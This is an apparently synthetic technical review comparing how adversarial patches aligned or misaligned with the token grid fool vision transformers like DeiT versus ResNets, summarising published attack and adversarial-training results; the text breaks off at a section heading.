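# Adversarial patches, the token grid of vision transformers, and adversarial training

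## Image tokens, adversarial patches and what alignment means

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image model that splits its input into equal squares and relates them to one another using a calculation called self-attention. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make the model give a wrong answer. The squares are fixed in place, but the attacker can put the patch anywhere, including exactly over one square or across the boundaries between squares so that it covers part of several. Researchers disagree about which placement does more harm, and the answer affects how to test image classifiers and how to train them to withstand patches.

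The literature uses "patch" both for the squares into which a vision transformer divides an image and for the region an attacker alters. Here, a *token* is one of those squares, together with the vector the model computes from it, and a *patch* is always the attacker's region. A patch is *aligned* if its edges lie on the lines of the token grid, so that it covers only whole tokens, and *misaligned* if its edges cut through tokens.

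### From pixels to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the ViT by changing the transformer, a design from language processing, as little as they could. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, so the ViT cuts the image into squares and turns each one into a token. An image of H × W pixels, cut into squares P pixels wide, gives N = HW/P² tokens. At the usual size of 224×224 pixels with 16-pixel squares, this is a 14×14 grid, or 196 tokens. Each token contains 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers.

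The model writes those 768 numbers as a row and multiplies the row by a matrix **E**, which has 768 rows and D columns and is the same for every token. It then adds a position vector, one for each place in the grid, which it learned in training. One extra learned vector, the class token, goes at the front of the sequence, and its final state supplies the classification. In symbols, token i enters the first layer as the vector

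$$\mathbf{t}_i = \mathbf{u}_i\,\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{g}_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

where **u**_i is the token's row of 768 numbers and **g**_i is its position vector. The class token, which has a position vector of its own, and the N token vectors together form the sequence **z** on which self-attention operates.

A ViT handles individual pixels only when it multiplies them by **E**, and a pixel's position inside its token determines which row of **E** applies to it. Moving a pattern 16 pixels to the right therefore changes only the position vectors, because the same weights still apply to each pixel. A shift of one pixel changes the weights applied to every pixel and moves those that cross a grid line into another token's vector.

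After this step the tokens interact. For each token the model computes three vectors, a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**, by multiplying the token's vector by learned matrices. Self-attention (SA) then takes the form

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top}/\sqrt{D_h}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(\mathbf{z}) = A\mathbf{v}$$

where D_h is the length of a query or key. The entry A_ij is the weight of token j in the new vector of token i. The softmax function makes the weights in each row positive and makes them sum to one, so each token's new vector is a weighted average over all tokens, near or far. Any weight that one token gains, the others lose. A ViT runs several such calculations ("heads") side by side in each layer, and follows them with a small network that processes every token separately.

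DeiT is the version of ViT used most often in tests of adversarial patches. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the ViT architecture but changed the training so that ImageNet alone (1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) was enough. Their three sizes, DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and DeiT-B, have token vectors of length 192, 384 and 768. They present DeiT-S as the counterpart of ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, and most of the comparisons below use that pair.

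### Sliding filters, and the models in between

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image instead of dividing it into tokens, and computes the same weighted sum at every position. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) presented the standard example, ResNet, which is a deep stack of mostly 3×3 filters with shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output. Its first layer uses 7×7 filters that move two pixels at a time. Because these positions overlap, a pixel away from the border contributes to between 9 and 16 of them, whereas in a ViT it contributes to exactly one token.

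Overlap and shared weights give a CNN translation equivariance, which means that when the input shifts, the internal feature map shifts with it (strictly, only for shifts that are multiples of the filter's step). Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that every layer of a CNN has this property and the preference for local structure. A ViT uses the image's two-dimensional layout only when it cuts the image into patches and when someone adapts its position vectors to a new resolution. It has to learn everything else about which tokens lie next to each other.

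Three further architectures mix these ingredients, which makes them useful for working out which ingredient matters.

*XCiT* (El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) keeps 16×16-pixel tokens but computes attention weights between feature channels instead of between tokens. Two 3×3 convolutions in every layer pass information between neighbouring tokens, and by default convolutional layers replace the single matrix **E**.

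Swin (Liu, Lin and colleagues, *Swin Transformer*, 2021) starts with much smaller tokens of 4×4 pixels. It computes attention only inside windows of 7×7 tokens, which shift by three tokens from one layer to the next. Deeper in the network, it merges tokens in groups of four, so each token covers 8×8 pixels, then 16×16, then 32×32.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a CNN made by changing a ResNet step by step to be more like Swin. One step replaced the overlapping first layer with 4×4 filters that advance four pixels at a time, so ConvNeXt has a grid but no attention. That change raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy only from 79.4% to 79.5%. The first layer seems to matter more under attack. In CNN experiments for *Robust Principles* (2023), overlapping filters with a step of two gave clearly better adversarial robustness than a non-overlapping 4×4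 first layer, although both designs beat a plain ResNet-50.

### The attacker and the patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the attack with a printed sticker. Put on a table beside other objects, it made a classifier report a toaster with 99% confidence. They wanted a single patch that would work on any scene and anywhere in view, so they optimised it over many images, distortions and locations at once. In the notation of a later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), A(p, x, t, l) stands for image x with patch p pasted at location l after a transformation t such as rotation or scaling. The attacker then looks for

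$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(y_t \mid A(p,x,t,l)\right)\right]$$

where y_t is the class that the attacker wants the model to report.

Work on alignment mostly uses a narrower and stronger attack. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) fill one position in one image with random noise, then adjust the noise for up to 10,000 steps to raise the model's loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Each pixel in the patch can take any valid value. The resulting patch works on that image but on hardly any others. They chose this attack because universal patches seldom succeed when they cover a single token, about 0.5% of the image, and models cannot be compared using attacks that all fail.

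Adjusting pixels in this way requires gradients, so the attacker must be white-box, meaning they have the model's weights and can compute how each pixel affects the loss. *PatchCleanser* (2021) notes that Brown and colleagues also assumed this access, as did LaVAN, the digital patch attack whose procedure Gu and colleagues follow. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the answers. White-box results therefore measure what a fully informed attacker could do. They are the right way to assess a model's weaknesses, but they poorly predict the effect of a sticker on a road sign.

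*STRAP-ViT* (2026) explains that a patch attack on a ViT inflates the column of A that belongs to the patch's token, which shifts the class token's weighted average towards that token. This description refers to a single token, which fits an aligned patch. A misaligned patch has pixels in two or four tokens, and researchers dispute whether it can shift the average as effectively.

### Three ways to count failures

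Gu and colleagues report the *fooling rate*. They take the images that both models under comparison classify correctly, attack them, and measure the share that each model then gets wrong. Other groups report *robust accuracy*, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If both measures use the same images and the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the fooling rate. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) reports 79.8% clean accuracy for its defended transformer and 46.3% robust accuracy under four simultaneous patches, each covering 1% of the image. On the same assumption, the attack fools the model on about 42% (1 − 46.3/79.8) of the images it would otherwise get right.

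*Worst-case accuracy* is stricter because it counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every placement or attack in the test. Suppose the model correctly classifies 7 images in 100 with aligned patches and 5 in 100 with misaligned patches. Worst-case accuracy over both is then at most 5%, and it is zero if no image is in both groups.

A robust-accuracy figure also depends on who picks the patch's position, which the figure alone may not show. Gu and colleagues specify the position before the attack begins. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, let the attacker choose it. Their attack tries every position briefly and then concentrates on the most promising fifth. Searching helps an attacker a great deal. If a patch had only a 5% chance of success at each of 196 positions, and the chances were independent,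 about one image in 23,000 would withstand all 196. Real positions are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but a fooling rate at given positions and a robust accuracy after a search still measure different things.

### Adversarial training

The usual remedy is to train on attacked images. Croce and Hein call adversarial training the most successful route to robust models and credit it to Madry and colleagues (2018). Its standard form is a minimum over a maximum:

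$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L\left(f_{\theta}(x'),\, y\right)\right]$$

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, L is the loss, y is the correct label of image x, and S(x) is the set of altered images that the training attack may produce. The inner maximization looks for the image in S(x) with the highest loss, and is usually approximated with a few gradient steps. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack finds.

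Everything depends on S(x). In *whole-image* (ℓ∞) adversarial training, every colour value may change, but each by at most a small amount ε. For ImageNet models a common choice is 4/255, four brightness levels out of 255. In *patch* adversarial training the altered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p, \qquad m \in M$$

where the mask m equals one on a small square and zero elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the patch p may contain any valid colours. Compared with a 16×16 patch, the whole-image attacker may alter 196 times as many numbers, each by about one sixty-fourth as much. Neither set contains the other, so robustness to one kind of attack does not logically imply robustness to the other. Any transfer between them is a matter for experiment.

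M is the list of placements used in training. Training on patches requires choosing whether M contains aligned squares, misaligned squares or both, a choice that whole-image training does not involve.

### A 16-pixel square on a 16-pixel grid

To say how far a patch is out of line, let a and b be the distances in pixels from its upper-left corner to the nearest grid lines on the left and above. The pair (a, b) is the *grid offset*, and each number runs from 0 to 15. A 16×16 patch then covers

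- (16−a)(16−b) pixels of the upper-left token,
- a(16−b) pixels of the upper-right token,
- (16−a)b pixels of the lower-left token,
- ab pixels of the lower-right token.

The four always add up to 256. The image size determines how many times each offset can occur. The upper-left corner of the patch can take 224 − 16 + 1 = 209 positions in each direction, which gives 209² = 43,681 placements. In each direction, 14 of the 209 positions fall on a grid line, and each other offset occurs 13 times.

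| Grid offset (a, b) | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), aligned | 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 196 |
| (1, 0) | 240 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 182 |
| (8, 0) | 128 | 128 | 0 | 0 | 182 |
| (1, 1) | 225 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 169 |
| (8, 8), centred on an intersection | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 169 |

A patch placed at random is therefore aligned about 0.45% of the time. It touches two tokens in 12.5% of placements and four in the remaining 87%. A split into four equal pieces is as rare as alignment. On average, the largest piece is about 144 pixels, a little over half of the patch.

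An attacker who moves the patch off the grid loses complete control of any one token. In DeiT-S, where a token's vector has 384 components, an aligned patch sets all 768 of the numbers that feed one vector. If **E** has full rank, that is enough to push the vector in any direction, though the limits on pixel values restrict how far. At offset (8, 8), the attacker still sets 768 numbers in total, but they are split evenly among four tokens. With 192 numbers in each, the push can span at most half of that token's dimensions. Control of the main token declines gradually as the patch moves. At offset (1, 0), the patch still sets 720 of that token's 768 numbers, so the geometry gives no reason to expect a sudden drop in the attack's effectiveness after a one-pixel shift, provided that the attacker optimises the patch again for its new position.

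Experimenters have meant different things by a misaligned patch. Croce and Hein compare the 196 aligned placements with the 169 at offset (8, 8). (One of their captions gives the overlap with each token as 4×4 pixels, but their text gives it as a quarter of a 16×16 token, which is 8×8.) Gu and colleagues place their non-aligned patch in a random area of the image, so its offset varies and usually divides it unevenly among tokens. ResNet-50 has no token grid, so Croce and Hein's results for it serve as a control. Swin and ConvNeXt have a grid with lines every four pixels, so patches at offsets (0, 0) and (8, 8) both align with it. The two placements divide differently among Swin's tokens only in its third stage, where a merged token spans 16 pixels, and by then attention has already mixed neighbouring tokens. Patch size also matters. On a 224×224 image, a patch covering 1% of the area, as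 in the *Filtered-ViT* tests, is about 22 pixels wide and cannot align with a 16-pixel grid.

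## The case that aligned patches are the greater danger to transformers

Gu and colleagues argue that aligned patches are more dangerous because an attacker who controls all the pixels of one token can shape its vector to draw most of the attention weight, so one small square outweighs the rest of the image. A patch that straddles a grid line controls no token completely, so it should do less harm. Their paper first appeared in 2021, and they published the final version at ECCV 2022, a computer-vision conference. They also produced most of the direct evidence for the argument.

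### Matched models and a long attack

Published transformers and CNNs differ in their training as well as their architecture, and training alone can change how easily a patch fools a model. In the supplement to the conference paper *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with and without weight standardization and group normalization, two techniques that rescale numbers inside a network. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.0% and 93.8%, but the fooling rate of a single patch rose from 35.9% with neither technique to 71.1% with both. Someone comparing off-the-shelf models could easily mistake an effect of that size for a difference between architectures.

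They therefore trained their own ResNets on ImageNet with the same recipe that Touvron and colleagues had used for DeiT. DeiT-S has 22 million parameters and 79.85% clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 has 25 million and 78.79%. The smaller pair match less closely, with 5 million parameters and 72.18% clean accuracy for DeiT-Ti and 12 million and 69.39% for ResNet-18.

Each of the attack's 10,000 steps moves a colour value by 2/255. A value can cross its whole valid range in 128 steps, so the attack has more than enough steps to reach any colour it needs. But it can still get stuck at a patch that no small change improves, which makes every fooling rate here a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

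In the earlier version of the paper, Gu and colleagues wrote that they attacked 100 randomly selected images that both models classify correctly. In the final version, they wrote that each rate is an average over 19,600 images. These descriptions would be consistent if they attacked 100 photographs once at each of the 196 aligned positions. The supplement's position-by-position rates support this reading, since they are whole percentages and their averages, 61.5% for DeiT-S and 30.6% for ResNet-50, match the headline figures exactly. The experiment thus covers every aligned position but few photographs. The standard error on the DeiT-S figure lies between about 0.3 percentage points, if the 19,600 attacks were independent, and nearly 5, if all 196 attacks on a photograph succeeded or failed together.

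Fooling rates for aligned patches, in percent, were as follows:

| Tokens attacked | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 | 30.6 | 63.3 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 95.4 | 59.3 | 95.8 | 73.8 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 |

A single patch fools DeiT-S twice as often as ResNet-50, a gap too large for the choice of photographs to explain. Successful attacks on the transformers also took fewer steps, averaging 294 for DeiT-S against 455 for ResNet-50, and 65 for DeiT-Ti against 342 for ResNet-18. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong class, chosen at random, success rates fell to 24.9% for DeiT-S and 7.4% for ResNet-50, but the ratio between them grew.

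### The same attack at a random place

So far every patch had covered whole tokens. Gu and colleagues then kept the patch at 16×16 pixels but placed it in a random area of the image. The final paper calls this a "ViT-agnostic" attack because the attacker does not need to know where the grid lines are. The fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9% on DeiT-S but changed little on ResNet-50, from 30.6% to 31.2%.

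Moving the patch from the 196 grid positions to random areas did not weaken the attack on ResNet-50, which suggests that the 13.6-point drop on DeiT-S comes from the way that model divides the image. If random areas were worse places for a patch in general, for example because they more often missed the object, the attack on ResNet-50 should have weakened too.

The drop was measured with random placement, which is only a mild form of misalignment. Gu and colleagues do not break the 47.9% down by grid offset, so they give no separate rate for a patch centred on an intersection. They report figures only for the larger pair of models, without confidence intervals.

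Alignment also accounts for only part of the transformer's weakness. The gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 is 30.9 points with aligned patches and 16.7 with random ones, so taking the patch off the grid removes a little under half of it. DeiT-S remains about one and a half times as easy to fool as ResNet-50, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer is still the more vulnerable model under this attack.

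Croce and Hein provide some independent support. Their stronger attack reduces DeiT-S to 0% accuracy whether or not the patch is aligned, but they found that aligned patches produce much higher loss on average.

### Moving a finished patch

In the random-placement test, the attacker optimises the patch for the position it will occupy. In another test, Gu and colleagues optimised a patch for one token, moved it without further optimisation, and counted how often it still fooled the model. The table gives the fooling rates in percent. The rows with an eight-pixel shift appear only in the 2021 version.

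| Shift in pixels | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | 0.06 | 2.54 | 0.22 |
| (0, 8) | 0.13 | 0.17 | 2.32 | 0.33 |
| (8, 8) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 0.23 |
| (0, 16) | 8.43 | 0.31 | 29.15 | 0.46 |
| (0, 32) | 4.26 | 0.48 | 18.19 | 0.56 |
| (16, 16) | 4.97 | 0.35 | 21.23 | 0.49 |

A shift of one pixel makes the patch ineffective on all four models. This alone isn't evidence about tokens, because ResNets have no token grid. It shows only that the attack's patterns depend on exact pixel positions. The rows for shifts of 16 and 32 pixels are more informative because the patch covers whole tokens again. At those shifts, its effect partly returns on the two transformers but stays below 1% on the two ResNets.

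The return occurs because all tokens share the matrix **E**, so the patch contributes the same vector to its new token after a shift of exactly 16 pixels, but not after a shift of one pixel.

Gu and colleagues describe the patch as "highly effective" when it lands exactly on another token. That is hard to accept for DeiT-S, where moving the patch to the next token cut its success rate from 61.5% to 8.43%, a loss of about six-sevenths. The phrase is fairer to DeiT-Ti, where the patch kept a little under half of its success rate, falling from 63.3% to 29.15%. Both models do show a strong contrast between aligned and misaligned shifts. On DeiT-S, the patch works about 31 times as often after a 16-pixel shift as after a one-pixel shift. Larger patches come closer to the description. In a shift test in the supplement, patches 112 pixels wide, which cover 49 tokens and a quarter of the image, fooled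 DeiT-S 5.25% of the time after a four-pixel shift and 34.5% after a 16-pixel shift. On ResNet-50, the rate was about 6% in both cases.

The patch also weakens with distance, from 8.43% one token away to 4.26% two tokens away. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a similar decline with another attack. They optimised a patch for the central token and copied it onto each of the other tokens in the same image, where it did noticeably more damage to nearby tokens than to distant ones. A patch that captured attention purely through its own pixels should work almost anywhere on the grid, so these patches evidently also rely on their surroundings or on the position vector of the token they were made for.

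### How one token could dominate a layer

DeiT is weak against adversarial patches but withstands accidental damage better than ResNet does, and any explanation has to account for both. Gu and colleagues took 10,000 images and applied 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to randomly chosen tokens at the highest severity. With 96 of the 196 tokens corrupted, DeiT-S misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%. Gu and colleagues attribute both the strength and the weakness to attention. It can protect the model by giving a corrupted token little weight, but an attacker can use the same flexibility to give one token a great deal of weight.

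Their analysis simplifies an attention step to a weighted sum, without the value matrix or the rest of the layer:

$$\mathbf{x}_i^{\,l} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j^{\,l-1} $$

Here **x**_i is the vector of token i, l is the layer, and A_ij is the softmax of the scores Z_ij, the scaled products of queries and keys. Suppose the attacker controls token k alone. In the first layer all the other tokens still have their original vectors, so for any other token i the attack changes only one of the scores, Z_ik. The sum then separates into two parts:

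$$\mathbf{x}_i^{\,1} = A_{ik}\,\mathbf{x}_k^{\,0} + (1-A_{ik})\,\mathbf{m}_i$$

where **m**_i is the weighted average of the tokens that the attacker cannot touch. The attacker has two ways to influence token i. They can change what token k contains, and they can raise A_ik, the weight it gets.

With the class token there are 197 tokens. If their scores are all equal, each has a weight of about 0.5%, so even a very strange token hardly changes the average. But the softmax is exponential, so a token's weight can rise quickly with its score. If token k scores 5.3 above the others, it gets half of the total weight, and at 7.5 above it gets 90%. Most of what token i passes to the next layer is then the attacker's vector. If this happens to many tokens at once, including the class token, little of the original image survives. Gu and colleagues describe the attacked state this way, with A_ik close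 to one and the other weights close to zero.

A simplified calculation shows why partial control might be so much worse for the attacker. It assumes that a token's score is linear in its pixel values and that each pixel contributes equally, ignoring the normalization step before attention. If full control of a token raises its score by 7.5, control of half its pixels raises it by 3.75, and control of a quarter by about 1.9. One fully controlled token then gets 90% of the attention weight, two half-controlled tokens get about 30% between them, and four quarter-controlled tokens get about 12%. The total rise in scores is the same, but because softmax exponentiates the scores, one large rise gains far more weight than several small ones.

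Real models have many layers with several attention heads in each, and an attack that fails to dominate the first layer can still gain influence in later ones. The measured drop with random placement, from 61.5% to 47.9%, is much smaller than this calculation would suggest.

Gu and colleagues offer two kinds of maps as evidence that attention moves to the patch. The first kind uses gradients to measure how strongly each pixel affects the score of the correct class. The patch covers 0.51% of the image but accounts for 1.98% of the total gradient on DeiT-S, nearly four times its share of the image. On ResNet-50 it accounts for 0.42%, slightly less than its share. The single most influential pixel lies inside the patch in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-S and 0.17% on ResNet-50. The second kind uses attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each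 input token contributes to the output. The rollout maps for DeiT highlight adversarial patches but not naturally corrupted ones.

These maps support a shift of attention towards the patch, but they don't show the patch taking over. Gu and colleagues concede that DeiT's main attention is still on the object in the gradient maps, and a share of about 2% is far from a weight close to one. Gradients may understate the effect, because a softmax output close to one barely responds to small changes in its inputs. In that case, however, the maps can't confirm a takeover either.

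The final step, from full control to partial control, has the least support. Gu and colleagues measured how often misaligned patches fool DeiT-S, but not how much attention those patches attract. In the 2021 version, they use the word "Intuitively" to introduce their claim that a misaligned patch manipulates attention less. The claim fits the drop in the fooling rate, but a misaligned patch also has less control over the contents of any one token, and that alone could produce the drop. To separate attention from other possible causes, they tested a smoothed softmax and architectures without attention.

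### Patch-Fool, an attack on whole tokens

Transformers had generally held up better than CNNs in tests where an attacker may change every pixel slightly, and Fu and colleagues wanted to find the conditions that reverse this result. They took their idea from attacks on language models that replace single words in a sentence. A token in a vision transformer corresponds to a word, so their attack, Patch-Fool, rewrites one whole token and leaves the rest of the image alone.

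The attack first has to choose its token. For each token j it adds up the attention that all tokens pay to j, over all heads h in layer l:

$$s_j^{(l)} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_{ij}^{(l,h)}$$

It then picks the token with the highest total. By default it uses the fifth layer, because in later layers each token's vector contains so much information from other tokens that it no longer corresponds well to one square of the image.

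Next, the attack changes the pixels of that token, p, to increase two quantities together:

$$J = J_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda \sum_l \sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_{ip}^{(l,h)}, \qquad \lambda = 0.002$$

J_CE is the ordinary classification loss. The second term is the attention that token p receives across all layers, so this attack pursues directly the effect that Gu and colleagues had inferred. The two goals can conflict, since a pattern that attracts attention does not necessarily cause an error. Whenever the attention gradient of a layer points against the classification gradient, Patch-Fool removes the conflicting part:

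$$\mathbf{d}_l \leftarrow \mathbf{d}_l - \frac{\langle \mathbf{d}_l, \mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{CE}}\rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{CE}}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{CE}} \qquad \text{if } \langle \mathbf{d}_l, \mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{CE}}\rangle \le 0$$

where **d**_l and **d**_CE are the two gradients. This correction matters a great deal. On DeiT-B, the attack left 22.12% robust accuracy with the classification loss alone and 18.95% with the corrected attention term. When Fu and colleagues simply added the two losses without the correction, robust accuracy was 63.46%, so the attack mostly failed.

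For the main comparison, they attacked 2,500 ImageNet images, with 250 steps per image. ResNets have no attention scores, so for them they chose the square with the largest average gradient. With one token attacked, robust accuracy was 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. (Their text gives the difference as 16.31 points, but the figures in their table differ by 17.75.) Clean accuracy was 79.53% for DeiT-S and 76.15% for ResNet-50, so the attack fooled DeiT-S on roughly 92% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly, and ResNet-50 on roughly 68%.

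The attention-based parts of Patch-Fool contributed little to this result. Fu and colleagues obtained both figures with the classification loss alone, to keep the comparison with ResNet fair. Choosing the token at random instead of by attention raised DeiT-S's robust accuracy only from 6.25% to 7.41%. Nearly all of the damage came from free control of one complete token, almost regardless of which token. This supports the view that aligned patches are dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that captured attention is the reason.

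Choosing the token at random also makes Fu and colleagues' test similar to the aligned test of Gu and colleagues, but the results differ widely. Fu and colleagues' robust accuracy of 7.41% corresponds to a fooling rate of about 91%, compared with 61.5% for Gu and colleagues. Fu and colleagues used different photographs and the official DeiT weights, which may account for part of the difference. They also used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and began with steps of 0.2 rather than 2/255. If the optimiser is the main reason, Gu and colleagues' 10,000-step attack missed many patches that would have worked, and its estimate of the gap between placements could also be inaccurate.

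Patch-Fool is also weaker evidence than the matched experiments for the claim that the transformer architecture itself is more vulnerable, because the official ResNets and the DeiTs had different training recipes. At the largest size, the CNN had almost no advantage when one token was attacked, with ResNet-152 keeping 22.64% robust accuracy and DeiT-B keeping 22.12%. With two tokens attacked, ResNet-152 had a clear lead, at 7.41% against 1.32%.

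### Partial control of a token

Fu and colleagues varied how much of a token the attacker may change, though they did not test a patch that crosses a grid line. Their Sparse Patch-Fool attack learns which pixels to alter and what to put there. They set the limit as a percentage of the image, which is converted to approximate pixel counts below. The other columns give robust accuracy in percent with one token under attack.

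| Pixels altered, out of 256 | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.99 | 57.01 |
| 50 | 59.74 | 48.96 |
| 151 | 26.84 | 30.69 |
| 201 | 16.63 | 26.52 |
| 251 | 7.89 | 24.00 |
| 256 | 6.25 | 24.00 |

DeiT-S is more robust than ResNet-50 when the attacker can change 50 pixels, but less robust at 151. Between 151 pixels and the complete token, DeiT-S loses another 20.6 points while ResNet-50 loses 6.7. Controlling the last part of a token therefore helps an attacker much more against the transformer, as the argument for aligned patches predicts. Limiting the strength of the changes also helps DeiT-S more than ResNet-50. When Fu and colleagues limited each colour value to a change of 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.83% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.16%. Gu and colleagues found that the same limit nearly closed the gap in their matched pair but did not reverse it, with fooling rates of 4.1%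 for DeiT-S and 2.9% for ResNet-50.

However, a misaligned patch gains part of other tokens as it loses part of one, and results from Sparse Patch-Fool suggest that spreading control across tokens can help the attacker. With about 251 pixels to change, the attack cut DeiT-S's accuracy to 7.89% when the pixels were confined to one token, 6.29% when they could be spread over two, and 3.61% over four. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 24.00% to 6.93% over the same range, so much of the gain probably comes from reaching more of the image. The attack also chose the most influential tokens and the individual pixels within them, whereas a patch centred on a grid intersection covers one fixed corner of each of four neighbouring tokens. Even so, partial control of four tokens harmed DeiT-S more than nearly complete control of one, which would be unexpected if the damage depended only on controlling a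 whole token.

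## The case that misaligned patches are at least as dangerous

An attacker who can put a patch anywhere needs only one placement that works. On this view, the robustness that matters is what remains after the attacker has tried every placement. A test with only aligned patches covers 196 of the 43,681 placements available to a 16-pixel square. Testing the rest can only lower a model's worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, so the aligned test overstates robustness if any other placement makes the model misclassify an additional image.

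In their 2022 workshop paper, Croce and Hein suggest that an attack might gain from partly changing several tokens, as a patch centred on a grid intersection does. They note that Gu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues had mostly used aligned patches. They conclude that, on networks that divide the image into tokens, an attacker should prefer covering several tokens to covering one. Their measurements support this conclusion less well than they support their warning against testing only aligned patches.

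### The margin loss and APGD

A comparison of patch placements can mislead if the attack gets stuck more often at one kind of placement, because that kind will then look safer than it is. Croce and Hein use a loss and an optimiser that, in earlier work on whole-image attacks, they had developed or tested for the problem of attacks getting stuck.

A classifier gives each class i a score z_i and reports the class with the highest score. For an image of class y, the margin loss is

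$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The loss is negative while the model's prediction is correct and positive once it is wrong. If the correct class scores 12 and the runner-up scores 9, the loss is −3, and the attacker must close a three-point gap.

Most earlier attacks raise the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

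$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

When the model is very confident, p_y is close to one and every other p_i is close to zero, so all the terms shrink together. Many attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so they work equally well with a small gradient until the computer rounds it to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a published defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack failed. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which leaves the model's decisions unchanged, made the same attack much more successful. The gradient of the margin loss does not contain the probabilities, so confidence alone does not shrink it.

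The optimiser is APGD, short for Auto-PGD. Ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and clips them back to valid values, always with the same step size. A large step overshoots good patches, and a small one can settle on the first mediocre patch it reaches. APGD starts with large steps and reduces them according to progress:

- Each update combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement.
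- At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not cut last time.
- After halving, it goes back to the best patch found so far and continues from there.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the available steps, so a run of 480 steps explores for 106 steps before its first possible cut. The intervals then get shorter.

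In the 2020 tests on 43 defended models, the loss mattered more than the optimiser. With the PGD variant that most often did best, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42%. Switching from that variant to APGD lowered it further, to 49.46%. Those attacks changed whole images slightly, so the relative sizes of these effects may be different for patches.

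### A search over every placement

Running a long attack at every position would be expensive, so Croce and Hein use a greedy search. They treat aligned and misaligned placements separately, and for each type the attack on an image proceeds as follows:

1. It optimises a patch at every placement of that type for 20 steps of APGD. The first steps move each colour value by half of its valid range, about 64 times as far as a step in the attack of Gu and colleagues.
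2. It ranks the placements by the loss they have reached and keeps the top 20%, which is about 39 aligned placements or 34 misaligned ones.
3. It optimises the patches at those placements for another 480 steps without moving them.

The model fails on the image if any of these patches makes it answer wrongly. The search takes about 22,600 steps for the aligned placements and 19,700 for the misaligned ones, whereas running 500 steps at each of the 196 aligned positions would take 98,000.

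The shortcut discards any placement where a strong patch exists but takes more than 20 steps to begin to show. If misaligned patches improve more slowly at first, the screening would put them at a disadvantage. Aligned patches also have a small advantage because there are 27 more aligned placements to try.

Croce and Hein ran the search on 1,000 ImageNet images with three normally trained models. The robust accuracies, in percent, come from the table in Croce and Hein's workshop version:

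| Placement of the patch | DeiT-S | XCiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Misaligned (centred on an intersection) | 0.0 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Worst case over both | 0.0 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

The columns are hard to compare with each other because the models are public ones trained with different recipes. Comparing rows within a column is easier because the network and images stay the same.

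DeiT-S and ResNet-50 did worse than earlier single-patch tests had suggested. In those tests, which Fu and colleagues ran on different images, DeiT-S kept 6.25% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.00%. The drop is much larger for ResNet-50, the CNN, and removes most of its apparent advantage over DeiT-S.

### The 26 images that only misaligned patches broke

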